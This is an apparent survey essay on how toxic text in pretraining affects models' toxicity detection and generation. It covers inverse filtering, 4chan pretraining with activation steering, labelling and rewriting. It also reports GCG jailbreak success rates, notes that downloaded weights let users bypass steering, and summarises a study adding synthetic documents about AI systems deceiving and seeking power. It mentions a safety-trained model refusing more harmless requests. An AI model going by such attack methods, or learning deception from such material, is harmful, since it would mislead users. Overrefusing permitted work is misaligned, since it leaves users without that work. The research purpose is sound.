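The inverse toxicity filter's largest gain, on Social Bias Frames, is 2.0 points against the first baseline but 0.1 against the second. There is reason to prefer the second, because the inverse toxicity model's score of 93.2 looks as though it belongs with the results listed with the quality filters. Those lie between 93.1 and 93.3, apart from the inverse quality filter. The other 23 results that Longpre and colleagues list for toxicity filters and for removing sources from the Pile all lie between 88.4 and 91.2 on this dataset. The researchers may have finetuned their models in two batches under slightly different conditions, with the inverse toxicity model in the later one, which could explain the gap, but the paper does not mention this.

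The average gain is 1.3 points against the second baseline, compared with 1.2 against the first, because larger gains on DynaHate offset a smaller gain on Social Bias Frames. The DynaHate gains against the second baseline are 2.6 points in round 3 and 2.2 in round 4.

The two baselines also give a rough idea of the noise, since they differ by 1.9, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.7 points on the four tests. If these differences are typical and the tests err independently, the difference between two equivalent models' four-test averages would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. The inverse model's gain is about twice that, which is suggestive but far weaker evidence than anyone would want before choosing the training text of an expensive model.

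Even this estimate may be too favourable. The unfiltered model is listed twice, each time with a toxic continuation for exactly 41.8 percent of harmless prompts, so the researchers may have finetuned and sampled the same pretrained model twice. If so, the gap between the baselines does not include variation from pretraining.

Three things suggest that the effect is real. The inverse model beat both baselines on all four tests. It also fits the trend among the ordinary filters, where toxicity identification gets worse as the filters remove more toxic text. Finally, Longpre and colleagues say they chose their experiments in advance and could not adjust them after seeing results, so this is probably not the best of many attempts.

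The rise in toxic output looks firmer. The inverse model has the highest rate of toxic output on harmless prompts of any model trained on C4, at 49.6 percent. The next highest is 46.0 percent, from the mildest quality filter. The size of the summary score is less certain. It would be about 21 percent instead of 15.6 against the second baseline, mostly because RepBias differs between the listings.

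Among the toxicity filters, the inverse filter gives the best identification on every dataset. The paper states this without limiting the comparison to toxicity filters, but the quality filter at *T* = 0.7 beats the inverse filter on Social Bias Frames and round 4 of DynaHate, ties with it on ToxiGen and trails it by 0.1 on round 3 of DynaHate. Most of these differences are too small to mean anything, so it is fair to conclude that the two filters performed equally well.

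The model trained with the quality filter produced toxic output for 44.7 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 49.6 percent for the model trained with the inverse toxicity filter. But the quality filter kept only 46 percent of the text and helped question answering a little less. A developer with plenty of web text might therefore prefer the quality filter, while one who is short of text has more reason to consider the inverse filter. The paper includes no model trained with both filters, though many developers considering an inverse filter would already have a quality filter.

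### The argument for accepting more toxic output

Longpre and colleagues conclude that "pretraining should target toxicity identification rather than curbing toxic generation". They reason that toxic text in pretraining improves identification, and that developers can reduce toxic output afterwards through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, or methods that steer its choice of words as it writes. By this reasoning, a developer should use pretraining for the ability that is hard to add later and reduce the unwanted behaviour in post-training.

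The case for inverse filtering is simplest for a company that only wants a classifier, because it does not need post-training to correct what the model writes. The paper's advice that people working on toxic domains "should intentionally apply inverse filters" fits this case. But the company would be pretraining a model from scratch for a gain of about one point, and finetuning a larger model or buying more labelled examples might well achieve more for the same money.

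For a general assistant, the argument for inverse filtering depends on post-training removing the extra toxicity, and nobody has shown this for the inverse model. Longpre and colleagues tested its output only as a base model. They also write that curation choices affect models "in ways that are not easily erased by subsequent finetuning", which gives some reason to doubt that later training would remove the toxicity.

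The two can be reconciled, because a model that has learned to write abuse can learn to refrain from it, while a short finetuning run may not make up for what a model never read. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* offers some support. Its models pretrained with some 4chan text wrote more toxic text as base models but less once the researchers steered them. But those researchers added abusive text, while the inverse filter removes clean text, and the two changes may respond differently to correction. The argument also fails for base models released or used without post-training, since nothing then reduces the extra toxicity before it reaches users.

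The argument for inverse filtering also assumes that post-training cannot supply the missing ability to identify toxic text. If it can, a developer could filter toxic text out of pretraining and repair identification later, and the argument would favour ordinary filtering instead. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on ToxiGen and found that the tuned versions were consistently better at telling toxic sentences from benign ones. Post-training may have taught the models to identify toxic text or only helped them apply what they already knew. The experiment cannot show which, because it did not vary the pretraining text. Settling the question would require giving the same post-training to an ordinarily filtered model, an unfiltered one and an inversely filtered one, then measuring identification and generation in all three.

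Longpre and colleagues measured the inverse filter's gain in finetuned classifiers, but people mostly use assistants by prompting them. The researchers suspected that results from finetuning and prompting would be strongly correlated, but did not test this.

### How well current models identify toxic text

The value of an inverse filter also depends on how much models can still improve at recognising abuse. Recent models already do this well without any special pretraining that their developers have announced, but they still disagree with human annotators fairly often.

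Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label 7,838 texts that language models had written and people had already judged. With only a prompt, it matched the human label for hate or no hate 86.6 percent of the time, the same accuracy as the best specialised detector in the study they were reproducing. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. It did worse on texts about some groups, including Black and Asian people.

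Models often flag harmless text as hateful. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested several models on 14,385 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of human-written posts, after removing those labelled merely offensive. Four general-purpose models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, caught between 94 and 98 percent of the hateful posts. But between 28 and 39 percent of the posts they flagged were not hateful according to the human labels, and their overall accuracy ranged from 71 to 82 percent. Such models mainly need to get better at judging harmless text that sounds hostile. More toxic pretraining text could improve or worsen that judgement. The inverse filter's AUC-ROC scores don't show which, because they don't depend on the threshold a model uses to flag text.

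Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the annotators. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 against human toxicity labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *PersonaHate* had three people label each of 400 generated texts, and the average kappa between two people was only 0.41. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ, but a model can hardly agree with people much better than people agree with each other, whatever text it was pretrained on.

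Finetuning on labelled examples can also give a model much of the ability to detect toxicity that an inverse filter is supposed to provide. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that finetuned versions of two small, old models, BERT and RoBERTa, detected toxicity slightly better than much larger prompted models such as GPT-4o. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, with no general web pages. Perspective did no better than chance on the same dataset, so a filter that relies on it may do poorly at finding the text from which a model should learn about abuse.

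Most of these figures come from small or older models, so the best current models may do better. None of the studies varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining, so they cannot show whether an inverse filter would improve a model of this kind. They show, however, that developers can now get a good classifier more cheaply than in 2023.

The inverse model's small size adds to the doubt. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to unfiltered data. It did not measure toxicity, but if models tolerate large changes to their training text, removing 8 percent of it may matter less in a bigger model than it seems to have mattered here.

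### Repeating the experiment

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the inverse toxicity filter. A team attempting one would have to train its own models and could not score the text the same way.

Perspective's scores have changed too much for that. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent drop, but its counts give 46 percent. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still did.

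Such changes can alter a study's conclusions. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford. The toxicity figures changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. In another case, a detoxification method's score on a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent only months after the method was published.

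What the inverse filter's 0.06 threshold removes therefore depends on the version of Perspective. If a later version scores web pages lower overall, as it did the test prompts, more than 7.8 percent of C4's text would fall below 0.06 and be removed. The toxic generation results also depend on the version, because a later one would probably classify fewer continuations as toxic.

Comparisons within the study are safer because Longpre and colleagues did most of their filtering and scoring within a short period. The unfiltered model is also listed at 41.8 percent both times it appears, which is a small sign that the scoring held steady between the two listings.

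Perspective still works at the time of writing, but in February Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas, so a team without a large quota already can no longer score a corpus the size of C4. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 toxicity datasets and benchmarks. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely another classifier matches Perspective, but not to identify which C4 documents scored below 0.06.

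Reusing the 0.06 threshold with a new classifier would make no sense, because 0.06 on one scale may correspond to 0.01 or 0.2 on another. It would be better to rank the documents by toxicity and remove the least toxic 7.8 percent of the tokens. Testing several cutoffs, such as 4, 8 and 16 percent, would show whether the effects grow as more text is removed. A control model trained with the same amount of text removed at random would show how much two models differ for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Each setting would need at least a few runs to distinguish a one-point gain from chance.

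## Adding toxic text on purpose: from abusive Reddit posts to 4chan

A developer can also raise the share of toxic text in a corpus by adding more of it. Several teams have tried this, and one also tested whether later training can remove the extra toxicity from the model's output, which Longpre and colleagues did not test.

### HateBERT and a deliberately toxic GPT-2

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) wanted to build a better abuse detector. They continued the pretraining of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, on about 1.5 million comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse or hate. Most of these comments are not openly abusive, and only about one in six contains a word from a list of offensive terms, but the training still visibly changed the model's predictions. For the blank in "women are ...", BERT's most likely word was "excluded"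 and HateBERT's was "stupid".

The researchers then finetuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets and compared their macro F1, which balances missed abuse against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. HateBERT scored 0.809 against BERT's 0.803 on offensive language, 0.765 against 0.727 on abuse, and 0.516 against 0.480 on hate speech. Each score is the average of five finetuning runs, which typically varied by about 0.01, so the gain on offensive language could be chance, but the other two probably aren't.

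HateBERT's advantage did not always carry over to other data. When the researchers finetuned both models on the hate-speech tweets and tested them on the other two sets, HateBERT did worse than BERT. It was also not consistently ahead on the datasets in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024). BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so some of HateBERT's gain may come from training on social media text of any kind. Comparing HateBERT with a BERT model trained further on ordinary Reddit comments would have shown how much.

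Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used toxic text to make a model's output less toxic. They ranked web pages by their Perspective scores and trained a copy of GPT-2 further on the most toxic 5 percent. The copy is used only for comparison. As the ordinary GPT-2 writes, the method compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and lowers GPT-2's probability for tokens that the toxic copy finds more likely. Suppose GPT-2 gives a token a probability of 2 percent and the toxic copy gives it 5 percent. With the paper's settings, the method multiplies GPT-2's probability by *e*^(−100 × 0.03), or about 0.05, which makes the token very unlikely to be chosen.

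On 1,225 prompts that reliably draw toxic text from language models, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 38.9 to 29.5 percent. Further training on the least toxic 5 percent of pages worked much better, bringing the share down to 11.2 percent. Combining that training with a toxic copy lowered it to 5.75 percent. The researchers did not report whether the writing got worse in other ways.

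### Why a model might need to see toxic text

Both projects trained a specialised model on toxic text, and that model didn't have to be polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three Harvard colleagues instead used toxic text to train a model that they later wanted to write politely. Earlier research had suggested that post-training bypasses a model's ability to produce abuse rather than removing it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the ability survives, it might be better for the model to have a clear concept of toxicity, which a developer can find and suppress.

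Their explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Activations further along the toxicity direction indicate more toxic text. A model has to represent more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap.

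Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between it and any other feature's direction:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Entanglement matters when editing a model's activations. If the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality.

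A crowded space can avoid this only up to a point. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the squared cosines of all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least *N*²/*M*. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this minimum is 36. The 12 self-pairs contribute 12, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs, or about 0.18 per pair on average. Taking the square root, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.43. The general formula, known as the Welch bound, is √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)).

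The researchers tested how entanglement depends on the training data with a tiny four-dimensional transformer, the type of network behind language models. Three generators produced its training text, each cycling through the same four symbols by its own rule. The 12 features are the four distinct sequences that each generator can produce. The researchers made one generator rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity.

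The rare generator's features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. Even common features therefore overlapped far more than the bound of 0.43 requires. The experiment supports the idea that a model represents a concept badly when it is rare in the training data, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit from making a concept more common than the others.

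C4 may be more toxic than Li and colleagues assume when they treat it as almost completely clean. In the copy that Longpre and colleagues used, about a quarter of the text was in documents with toxicity scores above 0.5. That copy had skipped the banned-word filter, so the standard version should be cleaner, but the model in this experiment with "0 percent toxic data" was probably still trained on a good deal of abuse.

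### Olmo-1B with 4chan in its diet

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and 4chan posts. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, so the training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share, with different random seeds. They describe 25 percent as deliberately excessive and do not recommend it.

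Models trained on a larger share of 4chan were better at identifying toxic text. The researchers tested this by showing each base model four worked examples and asking it whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic. This extends the finding of Longpre and colleagues, who measured identification only after finetuning and saw almost no change on ToxiGen. General ability hardly changed, with an average score of 51 or 52 percent on eight other benchmarks at every share.

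The researchers used probes to look inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations by drawing a flat boundary between two groups of examples. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers trained one probe per head to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements, using 80% of 8,960 texts for training and the rest for testing.

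Probes on the model with 25 percent 4chan were more accurate on average than probes on the C4 model (*p* = 0.0002, 95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points). More heads also reached especially high accuracy, which is useful because a developer can edit only those heads. But the significance test treats heads as independent evidence when they all belong to the same two networks. It shows that these two models differ, but gives little indication of how much two models trained on identical text would differ.

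The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model, including "stupid" and "mock". Most tokens in both lists are unrelated fragments, so the comparison adds little evidence.

The researchers measured entanglement directly only in the tiny transformer, because nobody knows how many features a real language model has. Higher probe accuracy is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, since a direction can be easy to find and still overlap with others.

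### Steering, preference training and finetuning

The researchers then set out to make the models polite, mainly through inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering. They picked the 30 attention heads whose activations best reveal toxicity and pushed those activations away from the toxic side as the model wrote, testing three strengths. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can turn it off.

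They also tried three other methods: a prompt asking for respectful output; supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better answer in each pair.

The table compares the C4 model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan. Perspective rated continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the treatment damaged the model more.

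| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
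| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts. With weak steering, it also did better than MEDA and INST, two methods that label training text with its toxicity.

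The DPO result is probably the most relevant to commercial models, because their developers commonly use preference training. It is also rather strange, because DPO lowered the C4 model's ToxiGen score by only 2.5 points but the 4chan model's by 22. The preference data was a general collection of better and worse answers, not designed to reduce toxicity. The gain from supervised finetuning was much smaller, at less than 2 points on ToxiGen, so the benefit of toxic pretraining depends heavily on how the developer trains the model afterward.

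Li and colleagues put the best share of 4chan data at about 10 percent. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered C4 model. For finetuning and DPO, 10 and 15 percent gave nearly the same results.

The theory does not predict this turning point. Identification kept improving up to 25 percent, and the favourable probe results come from a 25 percent model. If a clearer concept of toxicity were all that made a model easy to steer, the 25 percent model should have been the easiest. Perhaps a model trained on that much abusive text has more toxicity to remove, and this outweighs the advantage of a clearer concept.

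### The comparison at equal loss

The three steering strengths are not directly comparable across the two models. At the medium setting, loss rose by 0.12 in the C4 model and by 0.23 in the 4chan model. At the strong setting, it rose by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. In its usual form, this method shifts activations by an amount that depends partly on how widely they vary along the chosen direction, so the same setting can shift them much further in one model than in another.

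It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity at steering strengths that damage both equally. The table below gives a rough version of this comparison, based on the published figures. Values marked with an asterisk are linearly interpolated between the results at the two nearest steering strengths.

| Loss | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
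|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8* | 13.3 | 13.7* |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model keeps a large advantage throughout. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead is about 4 points with light steering and disappears as steering gets heavier. The claim that toxic pretraining gives a better trade-off between politeness and general ability therefore holds well on ToxiGen but only partly on RealToxicityPrompts.

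One possible reason is that the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen. If they also took the steering directions from those probes, the method would work best on text similar to ToxiGen. ToxiGen's statements are about minority groups, a common subject on the 4chan board that supplied the training text. This overlap could also help the 4chan model more than the other model.

The figures are also evidence against part of the entanglement theory. If the toxicity direction is less entangled, a developer should be able to remove toxicity with less damage to everything else, but the same setting did at least as much damage to the 4chan model. The theory could still be right if that setting also pushed the 4chan model further, and the model's toxicity on ToxiGen does fall more for each unit of added loss. Nobody has measured the overlap directly.

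Prompting and DPO avoid most of this difficulty because they left the two models with nearly equal loss. With prompting, the 4chan model did better by 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. With DPO, it did better by 11 and 17. These results are the best evidence for the central claim, although they come from only two pretraining runs per share.

### What else changes when a model reads 4chan

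The 10 percent model was trained on about 2 billion more tokens than the C4 model, because Li and colleagues added 4chan text without removing anything. This design rules out harm from having less clean text, but it also means that the models differ in how long they trained. The researchers compared models at equal token counts only on the MMLU exam. The extra training is unlikely to explain much, though, because the 4chan model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

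The source of the toxic text is a bigger problem. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts from about 3.4 million threads on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, posted between June 2016 and November 2019. Nearly all the posts are anonymous. Posters reply to each other by number and use slang that is rare elsewhere, such as "kek" for a laugh and "anon" for another poster. The conversation follows the news, with 390,000 posts on the day of the 2016 US election.

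A model trained on C4 and 4chan can learn to distinguish the two by format, vocabulary and subject as well as by abuse. Much of its toxicity may belong to a general tendency to write like a 4chan poster. Steering or DPO could suppress that whole tendency at once, which would make the model look unusually easy to detoxify. Abuse in C4 is scattered among blogs, novels and comment pages, with no common style to suppress.

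If this is what happened, the results may not carry over to toxic text from varied sources. Papasavva and colleagues attached Perspective scores to every post, so a team could check this fairly easily by training one model on high-scoring posts and another on low-scoring posts from the same board. If the second model became just as easy to detoxify, toxicity would not be the main cause.

It is also uncertain whether these results hold at larger scale. These models were trained on around 20 tokens per parameter, while many current models are trained on hundreds or thousands. A dataset of trillions of tokens contains a lot of abusive text even when that text is a tiny share of the total. If the number of abusive examples matters rather than their share, a large model's training data may already contain enough, and the best amount to add could be zero.

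### Resistance to attacks

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining protects a model against jailbreaks, inputs designed to make it produce harmful answers. They tried 200 harmful requests with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the C4 model and 82 percent of the time against the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent.

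One steered model had 92 successes and the other had 77, a gap of 15 requests. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +17 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models request by request might be more sensitive, but the researchers report only the totals.

Strong steering also damages the 4chan model badly. Its loss rises to 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, up from 14 without steering. For the C4 model, the equivalent number of tokens rises from about 13 to 18. Some attacks on the 4chan model may have failed because it could no longer give a coherent answer to anything.

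There is also a security argument against the whole approach. Li and colleagues start from the observation that post-training bypasses toxic abilities without removing them, and that the bypass is easy to undo. A model pretrained on 4chan then has a stronger toxic ability and no better protection against its use. This matters little if a company keeps the model on its own servers, but if anyone can download the weights, users can leave out the steering and get a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. It is unknown how well the DPO version would stay detoxified if users trained it further.

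### Later experiments with related text

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct rebuttal of the 4chan experiment. The nearest follow-up deals with text about badly behaved AI systems instead of abusive language. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave.

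The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action. Before post-training, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model without them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action less often than the model without them, 20.9 percent of the time compared with 33.5 percent. A third model, from whose corpus they had removed most discussion of AI, chose it 27.7 percent of the time.

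This is the same pattern as with 4chan, in a larger model and on a different kind of bad behaviour. The pattern also appeared on questions that none of the synthetic documents covered, where the rates were 14.5 and 31.3 percent. Tice and colleagues cite the 4chan study as a possible explanation.

However, when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining or later, the models ended up worse than the one without them, at 42.3 and 42.6 percent after post-training. A developer who tried to save money by adding toxic text to a nearly finished model might therefore get the opposite of the intended effect. A model may need more training to separate bad behaviour from everything else it has learned, though the experiment doesn't test this.

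Tice and colleagues had the resources to train only one model per condition. They also could not explain why the rate of harmful choices in the model with the added documents dropped sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, while the dose of bad text stayed the same. The reversal is therefore encouraging for Li and colleagues' idea but does not strongly confirm it.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. Among its 1.7-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests before post-training, at least with ordinary sampling. Probes also separated safe from harmful text more easily in models exposed to harmful material earlier. But the researchers had rewritten or labelled that material and added examples of refusals, so the models may have benefited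 from the warnings and refusals rather than the harmful content.

### Why adding toxic text differs from removing mild text

Adding 4chan text and inverse filtering both give toxic text a larger share of the corpus, but the changes are very different in size, so the 4chan results don't necessarily support the inverse filter. Text with toxicity scores above 0.95 makes up 2.3 percent of C4. Raising that share to 10 percent by removing milder text would mean discarding 77 percent of the corpus, while doing it by adding toxic text would make the corpus less than 9 percent larger. The inverse filter that Longpre and colleagues tested raised the share only to about 2.5 percent.

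Adding 4chan also brings in large amounts of a kind of abuse that C4 barely contains. A filter can't do this because it only removes text, so inverse filtering does little to help if models need many varied examples of abuse to form a clear concept of it.

Inverse filtering removes clean text, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately kept all of theirs. If an inversely filtered model is more toxic because clean text was removed, steering might not correct that toxicity as easily as it corrects the 4chan model's.

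The entanglement theory predicts little or no benefit from an inverse filter as mild as the one on C4. In the tiny transformer, entanglement fell when a neglected feature became several times more common, but the filter made toxic text only slightly more common. If the filter's small gain in identification is real, it probably has another cause.

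## Labelling, rewriting or outweighing harmful text instead of deleting it

The 4chan experiment and the inverse filter both leave toxic text unlabelled, so the model has to learn without labels that it shouldn't produce such text. A developer can instead label the text as toxic, rewrite it, train the model against it, or add enough good examples to outweigh it. Like the inverse filter, these methods aim to produce a model that recognises toxic text but doesn't write it, though few experiments with these methods tested both abilities.

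### Labels that work as a prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model which texts are toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split a corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. About a third of the samples scored below 0.1, and only 4 percent scored 0.5 or more. They put a label at the start of many samples in these two groups and left the samples in between unchanged.

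MEDA and INST are two methods of labelling pretraining text for toxicity. MEDA adds a score, such as "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", and INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods labelled 90 percent of the toxic samples. MEDA labelled half of the non-toxic samples, and INST labelled 90 percent of them. After training, users can put the non-toxic label in front of a prompt.

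For comparison, the researchers trained models on a filtered corpus, with every toxic sample replaced by a non-toxic one so that all models were trained on the same amount of text. The table shows how many RealToxicityPrompts prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

| Training text | Label in the prompt | 357M parameters | 1.3B | 8.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | none | 35% | 37% | 35% |
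| Toxic samples replaced | none | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| MEDA | none | 31% | 34% | not tested |
| INST | none | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| MEDA | non-toxic | 17% | 16% | not tested |
| INST | non-toxic | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Without a label in the prompt, the models trained on labelled text wrote toxic text slightly more often than those trained on filtered text. Labelling therefore lets the user control toxicity but does little to make the model polite by default. A user can also add the toxic label to get toxic text.

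The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of labelling, because the researchers did not try the sentence "This is a non-toxic post" on the other models, which might also have responded to it. The effect would probably have been small, since a prompt asking for respectful output in the 4chan experiment hardly changed what the C4 model wrote on RealToxicityPrompts.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested identification by showing each model 32 labelled examples from Social Bias Frames and asking it to classify more. The smaller models had AUC scores between 50 and 57, where 50 is guessing, so their results are weak evidence. At 8.3 billion parameters, the model trained on the unchanged corpus scored 54.7, the filtered one 61.0 and the INST one 61.7. The filtered model had read the smallest amount of toxic text but did better than the one trained on the unchanged corpus, which counts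 against the argument that a model must read toxic text to recognise it. But each score comes from one model, and even the best is poor.

The researchers also filtered whole documents, as most developers do. This cut the rate of toxic output by 4.6 percent, compared with 16 percent for filtering samples in a model of the same size. It also made the model 8 percent worse at identifying toxic text. The choice between documents and samples does not fully explain the gap, because the researchers did not replace the deleted documents and removed 2.5 percent of the documents, compared with 4.1 percent of the samples.

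Even the sample scores may be rough. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09 when the researchers submitted it whole and averaged 0.24 when they split it into pieces of up to 5,000 characters. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which could explain the difference. If so, many labels reflect only the opening of a sample.

### Rewriting harmful text

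Labels leave the harmful wording in place. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote much of it instead, in a procedure with several steps:

1. A GPT-4 model rated a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5. Two cheaper classifiers extended the ratings to the rest of the corpus, and the researchers used whichever score was higher.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, rewrote unsafe pages in one of 12 formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and explained why the content was sensitive. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
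3. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
4. The researchers inserted a special warning token at random points in harmful text, so that the model would learn to expect it there.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the warning token. The model writes several continuations in parallel, and SafeBeam drops those in which the warning token is most likely to come next. The researchers also tried teaching the token only during finetuning, but the model lost the association between the token and harmful text after further finetuning on harmless data.

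The complete procedure cut the success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The model did no worse on standard benchmarks but refused somewhat more harmless requests. Because the procedure combined filtering, rewriting, refusals and the warning token, it is unclear from this result how much the rewritten text contributed.

In one published example of rewriting, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The published part of the conversation leaves out the place and the year and adds the trees, which the original does not mention. The original caption was not abusive. A model trained on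 the new version learns how to talk about lynching with a child, but it may learn less history.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to stay closer to the original meaning. They finetuned a small model on hate speech from DynaHate, then prompted a larger model to rewrite the same posts politely. At each step, their method compares the two models' predictions and suppresses the tokens that the hateful model favours most. It generates several versions of each post and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

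The researchers then finetuned existing models on the rewritten posts. The share of ToxiGen prompts that led to toxic output fell from 54 to 18 percent for GPT2-XL and from 59 to 16 percent for Llama 2 7B. (The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting figure as 42 percent, but that is the score of two rival methods.) When a model was asked to rewrite the posts without suppressing any tokens, finetuning on the results lowered GPT2-XL's share only to 48 percent. The finetuned models also wrote more repetitively, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell by about half for both.

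These results provide little evidence about pretraining. Shao and colleagues did not train any model from scratch, compare rewriting with deletion, or test how well the models identify hate. They also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewritten posts and to score the models. A rewrite that keeps the meaning of a hateful claim may just state it more calmly, and a classifier that responds mainly to tone could miss that the claim is still hateful.

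### Training on safe text alone, and when to add the rest

If a model learns something useful from harmful text, training it only on safe text should make it worse. Sam and colleagues, all of whom also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with the same data and model size. They trained one model from the start on a mixture with the rewritten pages, refusals and, in one version of the experiment, warning tokens. Two others were trained only on safe text until they switched to the mixture, one after 20 percent of the 600 billion training tokens and the other after 60 percent. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout.

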